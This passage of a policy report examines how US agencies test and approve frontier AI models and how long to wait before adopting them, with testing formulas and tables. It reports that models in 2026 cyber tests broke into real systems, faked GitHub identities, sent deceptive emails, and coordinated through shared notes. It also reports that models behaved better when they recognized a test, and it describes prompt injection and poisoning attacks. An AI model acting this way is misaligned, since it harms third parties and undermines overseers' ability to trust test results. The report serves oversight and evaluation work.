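Someone in government also has to act on what the public finds. In September 2025, about two months after the antisemitic posts, GSA made a deal to offer Grok to agencies, although FedScoop reported that GSA's USAi platform did not include the model. By the time Grok reached GenAI.mil, officials had known about its public failures for more than a year. They may have concluded that the company had fixed the problems, but they have not published the evidence.

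Waiting for a security review also has drawbacks, even when the review catches a fault. According to congressional testimony cited by SecureWorld, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete exercise order in six weeks, a task that normally takes a larger staff six to nine months. Staff who have to wait for a better model lose some of that benefit and keep working with an older model that has its own faults.

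Some faults appear only with government data or missions, so the public would not find them however long it used a model. The Copilot email bug is a commercial example, because only organizations that label their emails could have noticed that Copilot was ignoring the labels. Government documents carry many more markings, including CUI labels, limits on distribution and levels of classification. A model might drop a marking from a summary, or combine paragraphs that different readers have permission to see, and no consumer would report it.

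Military users also make requests that civilians rarely do. A model may refuse a lawful request to plan an ambush, or misread the abbreviations in a logistics order. The public would not discover that a model sends heavy trucks over weak bridges, as in the convoy example, because few people ask a chatbot to route an Army convoy.

Foreign intelligence services have reasons to attack government users that ordinary criminals do not. They could write a prompt injection for the document format that one command uses, or try to poison a model's training data so that only its answers about one weapon system are wrong. Commercial customers would not notice either attack. The NSA has classified information about such attackers that lets it look for these weaknesses, but its 2024 review of Grok was classified, so outsiders could not repeat it or learn exactly what the NSA found.

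## Testing the model's behavior before and after release

The GSA team that found Grok too willing to comply with unsafe requests ran a behavioral evaluation, in which testers give a model requests and record its answers. IL5 accreditation does not require this kind of test, which examines what a model does rather than the security of the system that hosts it. An agency can run one alongside the security review, because the two need different testers and a model can answer made-up questions outside a government cloud. But the agency has to find testers and get their results to the authorizing official before the official signs.

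### A behavioral review, step by step

Suppose an agency wants its document chatbot to summarize contracts and email each summary to the contracting officer. Reviewers first write down the intended use and its worst outcomes. The chatbot could omit a clause, such as a termination deadline, and cost the government money. It could also follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's document and send a competitor's bid to an outside address. These failures need separate tests because omissions will probably be fairly common and limited in cost, while a leaked bid should be rare but serious.

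Developers publish their models' scores on general benchmarks, which help an agency make a shortlist but contain few government contracts. To test for omissions, the agency can build a task set from contracts, in the same way it would for a model update. To test for leaks, it can plant instructions in dummy contracts and check whether an email goes out.

The testers run both sets on the chatbot as staff will use it, with its standing instructions, filters and links to other systems. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give government evaluators models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing these models helps evaluators find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how often the finished chatbot will fail.

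The agency sets the pass marks in advance, as for a model update. For omissions, the natural comparison is with current practice. If contracting officers working alone miss an important clause in 3 percent of contracts, a chatbot that does so in 2 percent is an improvement. For leaks, the agency will want no failures at all in the test, and has to decide how many clean trials are enough. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the number of clean trials needed to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*:

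*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Running this many trials is practical because a computer can grade them by checking whether an email went to an outside address, whereas people have to read the summaries.

The formula assumes that the test documents are a fair sample of real attacks. Real attackers search for a wording that works and then reuse it, so the agency also needs outsiders to attack the chatbot. They should know prompt injection well and have had no part in building the application. The agency gives them a limited time, perhaps two weeks, then fixes the weaknesses they find and adds every successful attack to the test set.

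Once the chatbot is in use, reviewers keep sampling its summaries, and the system logs every address it writes to. The agency also has to decide what counts as an incident. Ordinary security procedures cover a leaked bid but probably not a clause missing from a summary. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in military, intelligence and other national security work, defines "AI incident response" more broadly to include recovery from unintentional declines in performance. A civilian agency could adopt the same definition and name someone with the authority to switch off the email function immediately.

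The simplest way to get all this to the authorizing official is to write the pass marks into the system's requirements, so that assessors have to test the system against them.

### Who has a duty to test

The main civilian rule is OMB memorandum M-25-21, dated April 3, 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, maintain human oversight and let affected people appeal. They had until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency must stop a use that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency without access to the model's internals can test it by sending the service questions and examining the answers, which suits a rented frontier model.

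One likely example is REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs program that uses health records to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that the program may flag veterans incorrectly or inequitably, partly because the model explicitly uses race. The contract chatbot might fall outside the rule because the contracting officer makes the decision and may read the whole contract first. M-25-21 also puts the chief AI officer in charge of this work, so an authorizing official may not see the test results unless the agency arranges it.

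M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. For these, NSPM-11 requires tests of both security and functionality, and directs the defense secretary, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days (by October 3, 2026). The White House may review the methods before publication, and some may stay classified. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A provider that replaced the model behind such a system and gave notice afterward, as FedRAMP allows for adaptive changes, might violate that condition. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but does not explain how to resolve a conflict between this instruction and the approval requirement.

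Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to form a team by June 1, 2026, to assess AI models, to produce a common assessment framework a year later, and to assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The framework could give authorizing officials a standard report on each model, but only after several more generations of models have appeared. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Section 6602 covers the use of AI by intelligence agencies, and another provision directs senior defense leaders to track progress toward artificial general intelligence. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the department could meet Congress's requirements for the steering committee responsible for that work while postponing the hard policy questions.

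### The Pentagon's test office

The Defense Department already has an independent tester, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It oversees tests of whether equipment works in realistic conditions, and by law it approves the operational test plans of major weapon programs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The office shrank from 94 people to about 45. Because a chatbot subscription is not a major weapon program, the office now has less reason to test one.

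GAO's review concerned weapons, but its findings also apply to software. It compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital models of the product and asking users for feedback throughout. The rules for the software pathway included some of these practices, but the rules for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a further reduction in test oversight, too late for GAO to assess.

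GAO also noted that weapon programs often blame testing for delays, but in its experience, tests more often reveal that the original plan was unrealistic. Similarly, if an AI model fails its behavioral test shortly before launch, the test could be blamed for a delay caused by choosing an unsuitable model.

### The Commerce Department's AI center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has the most experience testing frontier models for the government. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had been making models available to CAISI since 2024, according to The James Madison Institute, a think tank. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It mainly tests for capabilities and risks relevant to national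 security, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

These results probably do not reach most authorizing officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An official at the Department of Agriculture who is deciding whether to authorize a chatbot may therefore not know that CAISI tested the chatbot's model, or what CAISI found.

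CAISI's work with GSA is more useful to such an official. Under a memorandum described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, CAISI supports evaluations on USAi, the platform where agencies can compare models. CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and test models hands-on, according to MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. It will also write guidelines for tests before deployment and provide tools to measure performance afterward, according to ExecutiveGov. More than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026). An agency on the platform can get results for the models it is considering, but it still has to test them on its own documents.

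### Testing before the public release

A test that finishes before a model goes on sale adds nothing to the authorization lag. If an agency could use a model 30 days before its release, it could complete the eight working days of grading in that time. On release day, the agency would only need to confirm that the model on sale was the version it had tested, and could then immediately start the trial with a small group of staff.

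Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary route for the government to get early access to new models. The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

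The order does little to help agencies learn how well a model does their work. It covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the NSA director uses classified benchmarks to decide which ones qualify. A high score on these benchmarks indicates skill at hacking but not accuracy in reading contracts. The order lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention authorizing officials. Early access also comes with limits on use and disclosure, which could prevent an agency from running its own tasks during the 30 days.

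Officials briefed companies on the resulting framework at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on people familiar with the process and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and reviewers keep them in high-security environments. Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the framework, even though an agency can run one on its own servers.

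The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered and who could see it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump to release it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next day that he had not. The benchmarks may need to stay secret because they could help attackers. The list of reviewed models is much less sensitive, and authorizing officials could use it.

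Early testing can also delay the release itself. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that CAISI's tests had not appreciably slowed releases and their results were for information only. OpenAI later began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, the day before general sale. The 13-day delay does not count toward the authorization lag because commercial customers waited too.

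### The companies' commitments of December 2026

In September 2026, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the accord as an alternative to regulation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force that oversees AI policy told developers to report incidents. The accord had no dates until December 3, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to several.

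By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

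These audits would cover the companies' controls over their models, which matters for an agency that lets a model act on its own. The companies choose and pay the auditors, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP, so the same doubts about independence apply. An agency that wants the auditors' findings will probably have to ask for them in its contract.

The table compares the main sources of behavioral testing from an authorizing official's point of view.

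| Source of testing | What it covers | When | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | High-impact uses outside national security systems | Before and during use | The agency's AI staff; the authorizing official if the agency arranges it |
| NSPM-11 | AI in national security systems | Before and during use | Depends on methods that may stay classified |
| Section 1533 | The Defense Department's AI models | Framework due June 2027 | The department's assessment team |
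| CAISI agreements | Mainly national security capabilities and risks | Before and after release | Developers and government evaluators |
| USAi | Models that agencies are considering | Before agencies adopt them | Agencies on the platform |
| EO 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Reviewers; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| December commitments | The companies' own controls | No date for finishing | The companies and their boards |

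### When cyber tests reached real systems

During hacking tests in 2026, several companies' models attacked real organizations. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because Irregular, the outside company running the test, had misconfigured the test environment. According to Nolan, the model then found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. Irregular compared the error to one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents.

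OpenAI's case lasted longer. Its researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to early May. Agents testing an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

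The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its July tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real projects. The institute had deliberately provided internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figures do not show how often the commercial products would take such actions. It also stressed that the actions came from a few connected behaviors. Agencies received GPT-5.6 Sol in August under a FedRAMP authorization that did not depend on what the model had done in July.

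Conventional security would have prevented some of this harm. A firewall that blocked all outgoing traffic would have kept Muse Spark inside the test, and the institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. An agency therefore needs a secure environment before it tests a model that can use other software. But testing behind such a firewall would not show whether a model respects limits when it has access, and a deployed agent needs some access to be useful.

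### Why a passed test can mislead

The incidents also show how hard it is to predict a model's behavior from a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that mistakes a real task for a test can therefore do damage it might otherwise avoid.

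Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The UK institute replayed its scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from models behaving better when they recognize a test, but the two are hard to tell apart.

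Testing will understate a model's failure rate if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If its true failure rate is *p* and it recognizes a share *r* of tests, testers will observe a rate of only *p*(1 − *r*). A model that fails in 1 percent of real cases and recognizes 80 percent of tests will appear to fail in 0.2 percent. The 299 clean trials needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 would then provide only as much evidence as about 60 trials that the model did not recognize as tests. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials can rule out that rate.

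Asking a model what it would do, as a questionnaire about values does, is an even weaker test. The institute found that Mythos 5, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful, but in the replay it attacked just as often after testers told it the target was a real, unrelated person.

Agencies can reduce the problem by building tests from real documents, removing obvious signs of a test, and comparing the results with records of the same tasks in normal use. If a chatbot omits clauses in 2 percent of test contracts but in 5 percent of the contracts reviewers later sample from normal use, the test set was probably too easy or the model behaved differently during testing. For actions that could do serious harm, the agency should rely on limited permissions and human approval instead of a test score. For example, it could allow the contract chatbot to send email only to addresses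 inside the agency.

### Proposals for independent evaluators

An agency rarely has enough specialists to do all of this testing itself. The larger difficulty, as Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, is that the government is one of the biggest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Several proposals would bring in an evaluator independent of both the developers and the officials who want the model.

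In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under EO 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These nonprofit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government. They have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

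Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts. Those contracts are also a weakness, because the centers would be independent of OpenAI or Google but not of a department that wants new models in use within 30 days. Publishing the test methods, and as many of the results as security allows, would make it harder for a client to press for a favorable report.

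Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on July 14. Participants in a Lawfare podcast compared it to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. They saw benefits in that approach but worried that foreign allies might not trust an industry-funded American standard-setter. An industry body could afford to hire skilled testers, which government offices struggle to do, but it would have little reason to report that one of its funders' models reads Army logistics orders badly.

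Commentators disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the voluntary approach failed in the Anthropic dispute and that unpredictable pauses push customers toward Chinese models, so the country needs a formal review body. The James Madison Institute considers voluntary CAISI testing enough and fears that officials who could block a model would use that power to extract political concessions. Another Lawfare article argues that the president probably can't legally force companies to submit models but doesn't need to, because the leading developers already submit theirs. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear rules with court review, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one such bill, would put a civilian agency in charge.

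That dispute is mostly about who may stop a model's release to the public. An authorizing official needs only a report on how the model performs the agency's own task, written by someone with no stake in the result. The research centers could provide such reports under their existing defense contracts, without any new law. Civilian agencies could ask CAISI for them through USAi, though adding agencies to the platform would increase CAISI's testing workload.

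## Deciding how long to wait

OpenAI alone has been releasing a new model every two or three months, and with each release an agency can switch at once or wait while its own testers and other customers look for faults. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a general rule that favors speed.

### The January 2026 memo

In a January 9 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline will be a primary criterion in future purchases, so a company that updates slowly could lose a contract to a faster one. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its guide for contractors,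 *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, predicts friction with the safety restrictions that AI companies build into commercial products, because the memo also demands models that support any lawful military use.

Hegseth also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, so he was accepting that some models won't always do so. He estimated neither risk, and he applied the statement to every use of AI, from office work to battle management.

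The memo lists ATOs, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to remove. Hegseth directed Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that is not in statute. FISMA requires agencies to protect information in proportion to the potential harm and to test safeguards every year, so the board cannot waive those duties. Much of the rest of the ATO procedure, including the signature, is policy, but it is unclear whether a Pentagon board can waive a policy that OMB wrote.

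The CDAO also oversees the responsible use of AI across the department and has reported to Michael since August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Michael therefore supervises both the removal of barriers and the office that is supposed to build trust in AI through testing.

The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on particular uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, October 2026).

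### Whether the Pentagon meets its target

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how often it meets the 30-day target. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on deployment speed, but they go to his deputy and to Michael.

Whether Google's Gemini met the target depends on what counts as deployment, which the memo does not define. The department added Gemini 3.1 Pro to GenAI.mil on April 27 (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026), but users had already worked with a preview for several weeks (Nextgov/FCW, *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026).

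OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed the target, reaching GenAI.mil 179 days after its commercial release. On the day it launched there, a department official told DefenseScoop that "we are moving at wartime speed". Much of the delay came from the one-time work of building the service, so the next update will be a fairer test. But GPT-5.6 Terra, the successor that OpenAI promised for "soon", had already been on public sale for 53 days when GPT-5.4 reached GenAI.mil.

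Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department also missed the memo's July deadline for showing first results from its priority AI projects, and had made no statement about their status by mid-August. They write that the president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also required deployment within a month, but its public text does not include that deadline. It did give agencies until October 3 to revise their purchasing so that national security staff get the same models as the public. On November 18 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

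### Other costs of waiting

According to ExecutiveGov, Cameron Stanley, who heads the renamed office, has said that an ATO can take up to two years, so models may be outdated before they reach users. The department is piloting AI agents that fill in parts of the ATO paperwork. If the agents work, they would shorten the wait without removing any test.

Staff who lack good tools at work may turn to tools the government has not approved. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home were enough for work that would take four hours on government systems. The remark is evidence of temptation, though the official did not say that any government information went into the home account. The official complained that GenAI.mil lacked a programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox, and a newer model in the same chat window would have had the same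 limits. Still, a long delay makes it more likely that someone will paste sensitive files into a private account.

Hegseth's memo describes new models as "more robust every day", which implies that attackers can manipulate old ones more easily. This is plausible, since developers can train a new model on attacks that worked against its predecessor. But the memo includes no measurements, and the benefit depends on whether the weakness is in the model or in the application around it. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, sent stolen data out through gaps in the application, which a new model would not have closed. An agency can measure the difference by running its planted-instruction test on both versions.

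Of the harms that waiting can cause, falling behind other countries is the hardest to measure. The White House stated in NSPM-11 that competitors had continued to deploy AI for military and intelligence purposes while American bureaucracy slowed adoption, but it gave no figures. GAO also reports heavy investment by adversaries. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that Stanley called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He was answering calls to slow the development of AI, not discussing whether an agency should test a finished model for a few weeks.

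### Replies to the case for speed

Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers. But they argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force uses a technology, not on who fields the most advanced version first. In their view, a 30-day mandate defeats its own purpose if it crowds out evaluation, because operators come to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and stop using it. They also fear the opposite error, automation bias, in which people defer to a machine because its answers are articulate and precise.

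For evidence on reliability, they cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now several generations old. If newer models invent answers less often, the figures are partly an argument for upgrading.

Errors also spread faster through a shared tool than through an office of people who make different mistakes. GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week of September. If each had asked five questions, a new fault affecting one answer in 10,000 would have produced more than 1,000 bad answers that week.

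Reviewers are short of staff to find such faults. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that no requirement for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the results (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The department reported 378 AI uses, so ten selected cases cannot show how common these gaps are. Kane and Chaudhry add that the number of AI vendors cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1 without a matching increase in evaluators. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential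 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC is more critical of the administration as a whole, accusing NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Rapid adoption can make the government dependent on a vendor before anyone has planned how to leave. Michael acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department, according to Fortune (2026). The department has turned to several vendors, and Hegseth's memo requires modular designs that let the military replace one component without rebuilding the rest.

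There is little evidence that using the newest model changes results. In March, while arguing that the military could easily replace Claude, Michael called the four leading models largely interchangeable, according to Breaking Defense. He was comparing models of the same generation, so his remark doesn't show how much users lose by working with a six-month-old model. The Army corps that sped up its exercise planning with GenAI.mil was comparing AI with no AI, so its experience is better evidence for having a good model than for having the latest one.

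### A formula for the wait

Both sides are making claims about quantities that a simple formula can combine. Let *V* be the cost of each day without the new model, meaning the benefit of the new model over whatever staff use now. Let *p* be the probability that the new model has a serious fault, and *H* the harm if the agency adopts it before anyone finds the fault. Other people's use reveals faults at a rate *r* per day, so the chance that a fault is still hidden after *d* days is e^(−*rd*). The expected cost of waiting *d* days is then:

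*C*(*d*) = *V*·*d* + *p*·*H*·e^(−*rd*)

The first term grows with every day of waiting and the second shrinks. The best time to stop is when one more day costs as much as it saves, which happens when *V* = *r*·*p*·*H*·e^(−*rd*). Solving for *d* gives:

*d* = (1/*r*)·ln(*p*·*H*·*r* ÷ *V*)

If the result is negative, the agency should not wait at all. The first day of waiting prevents roughly *p*·*H*·*r* in harm, and if that is less than *V*, waiting even one day is not worthwhile.

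Suppose *V* is 1, so that losses are measured in days of benefit from the upgrade. Suppose also that *p* is 0.05 and the public takes 14 days on average to find a fault (*r* = 1/14). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a government system.

| Harm (*H*) | Best wait | Cost at the best wait | Cost with no wait | Cost after 30 days | Cost after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
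| 100 | None | 5 | 5 | 31 | 180 |
| 1,000 | About 18 days | 32 | 50 | 36 | 180 |
| 10,000 | About 50 days | 64 | 500 | 89 | 180 |

Each tenfold increase in harm adds only about 32 days to the wait, so an agency can be quite wrong about *H* and still choose a reasonable wait. Guessing too low is the worse mistake. Waiting 18 days when the true harm is 10,000 results in a loss of about 158 instead of 64, while waiting 50 days when the harm is only 1,000 results in a loss of 51 instead of 32.

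With these numbers, a wait of exactly 30 days is best when the harm is about 2,400 times the daily benefit. Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment amounts to saying that *V* is large compared with *p*·*H*·*r* in every use. This is believable for a tool that drafts emails, where the harm is small. It can also be true in war, because a tenfold increase in *V* cuts the 50-day wait to 18. Applying it as a general rule in peacetime would require evidence about *V*, and the department has published none. A wait of 180 days is a poor choice in every row, because the public finds almost everything it will ever find long before then.

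The number of users should affect the wait less than the argument about errors at scale suggests. Doubling the users doubles both the benefit of the upgrade and most kinds of harm, so the best wait stays the same. A larger number of users justifies a longer wait only when the harm grows faster than the benefit.

### Where the formula fails

Public use never reveals some faults, such as dropping classification markings. If the public can find only half of the serious faults, the best wait for a harm of 10,000 falls from 50 days to about 40, because waiting reveals fewer faults. However long the agency waits, the hidden faults leave an expected harm of 250. Only the agency's own tests can reduce that harm, and a test that caught four-fifths of the hidden faults would reduce it by 200, four times the loss from the original 50-day wait.

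Very slow discovery has a similar effect. EchoLeak went unnoticed for more than 400 days after Copilot's launch. If faults took 400 days to find on average, the formula would give a recommended wait of 89 days at a harm of 10,000. That wait would reduce the expected cost only from 500 to 489, so waiting is a poor defense against attacks of this kind.

The calculation also depends on other people using the model first. Government agencies are a small part of the market for a commercial chatbot, so their waiting hardly slows public discovery. But if every agency waits for the others, nobody finds the faults that only government users could find. Even if discovery only slows by half, the best wait for the highest harm rises from 50 days to 81, which gives each agency a reason to wait even longer. One solution is to appoint a few offices to go first, let them choose tasks where mistakes do little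 harm, and share their results, perhaps through GSA's USAi platform.

A single number for harm also does not show whether the harm can be repaired. A wrong benefits decision does more harm the longer it stands, so *H* is smaller for an agency that can detect the fault and restore the old model quickly. Cutting the harm to a tenth this way shortens the best wait by the same 32 days. But restoring the old model cannot undo the leak of a war plan or the killing of a person by mistake. For harm like that, minimizing an average is the wrong goal, because good results on most occasions do not make up for the exception. An agency that waits can also still adopt the model later, whereas adopting it too early can cause harm that the agency cannot undo. Uses that risk such harm need a human decision or a technical limit between the model and the harm, whatever wait the formula gives.

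### Default waits for four kinds of use

Michael compared the rules for the "average employee" on GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, and distinguished those employees from troops in Central Command, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The comparison fits drafting well but agents badly, because an agent, unlike a browser, decides for itself which page to open next.

The table lists a proposed default wait for each kind of use, counted from the model's public release. Security approval and behavioral testing run during the wait and extend it only if they take longer.

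| Use | Default wait | Tests before general use | How to withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summaries that a person checks | None for volunteers, one week for everyone else | About 110 documents, plus a check that markings survive | An administrator restores the old version |
| Decisions about people | 30 days | About 900 past cases, with separate sets for groups at particular risk | Restore the old version and reopen affected decisions |
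| Agents with access to systems | 50 days before they may act without approval | About 3,000 planted instructions without a failure, and an attack by outsiders | Cancel the agent's credentials, then undo its logged actions |
| Targeting support | No automatic date; plan for about 90 days beside the current model | Classified tasks and exercises with the officers who will use it | Return to a rehearsed procedure without the model, or to a second approved model |

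For drafting, the formula gives a wait of zero at a harm of 100. The one-week wait is a precaution against glaring faults like those in GPT-4o and Grok, which surfaced within three days. If the public found faults in three days on average, the best wait would be about a day and a half, even at that low harm. Volunteers can start immediately because they know the model is new and read its work closely.

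Decisions about people include those made in benefits, hiring and health programs, such as the one that flags veterans at risk of suicide. An update needs 18 working days of testing and release to a small group, which fits within thirty days if the agency already has a set of past cases to test on. The agency must check results separately for any group that the model might treat worse. The system should record which model version contributed to each decision, so that staff can find and reopen the affected cases if a fault appears later. M-25-21 already requires testing and appeals for high-impact uses outside national security.

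Agents need the most careful classification, because an ordinary chatbot can become one without anyone approving a new system. GenAI.mil users had built more than 100,000 agents by April, according to Nextgov/FCW, yet in September the official who praised Claude complained of being unable to build agents there. The word "agent" probably means different things in the two accounts. An assistant with saved instructions belongs with drafting, while a program that can send email or change records belongs with agents. During the 50 days, staff can still use an agent if a person approves each action. This gives them some of the benefit and gives the agency a record of what the agent would have done alone. Withdrawing the model is not enough, because an agent may have created accounts or files that remain afterward.

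Accounts differ on how the military uses AI to choose targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. In June, DefenseScoop quoted Michael as saying that the military still developed its target lists "independent of AI". Even if officers draw up every list, software that ranks the entries influences what they strike first, so it should be in this tier. At 1,000 recommendations a day, an error rate of 1 percent would mean ten wrong ones daily. The public's experience is almost no help in judging a model for targeting, so the 90 days are for testing rather than waiting. They match one of Maven's delivery cycles, during which the new model can process the same intelligence as the current one without commanders seeing its answers.

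In every tier, someone should rehearse withdrawing the model before it is released. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and still ran late. A withdrawal that slow would do little to limit the harm from a fault.

Drafting and decisions about people can meet the Pentagon's target, but autonomous agents and targeting support would miss it. The department could apply the target to all four uses by measuring to the day a vendor delivers a model to government testers. That would be a better procurement criterion, since the vendor controls delivery but not the department's tests. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the old version available beyond the longest wait, so that its retirement does not force the department to decide early.

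Some missions will justify an exception to the default wait. The strongest reason for one is that delay would be unusually harmful, as in a live operation in which the current tool is failing. The official who grants the exception should give the reason in writing and set an end date. NSPM-11 sets a precedent in its rules for vendors that violate its policies. Agencies may keep such a vendor for at most a year and must report each exception to the White House within 30 days. An exception here could follow the same pattern and shorten only the wait, leaving the tests and the means of withdrawal in place.
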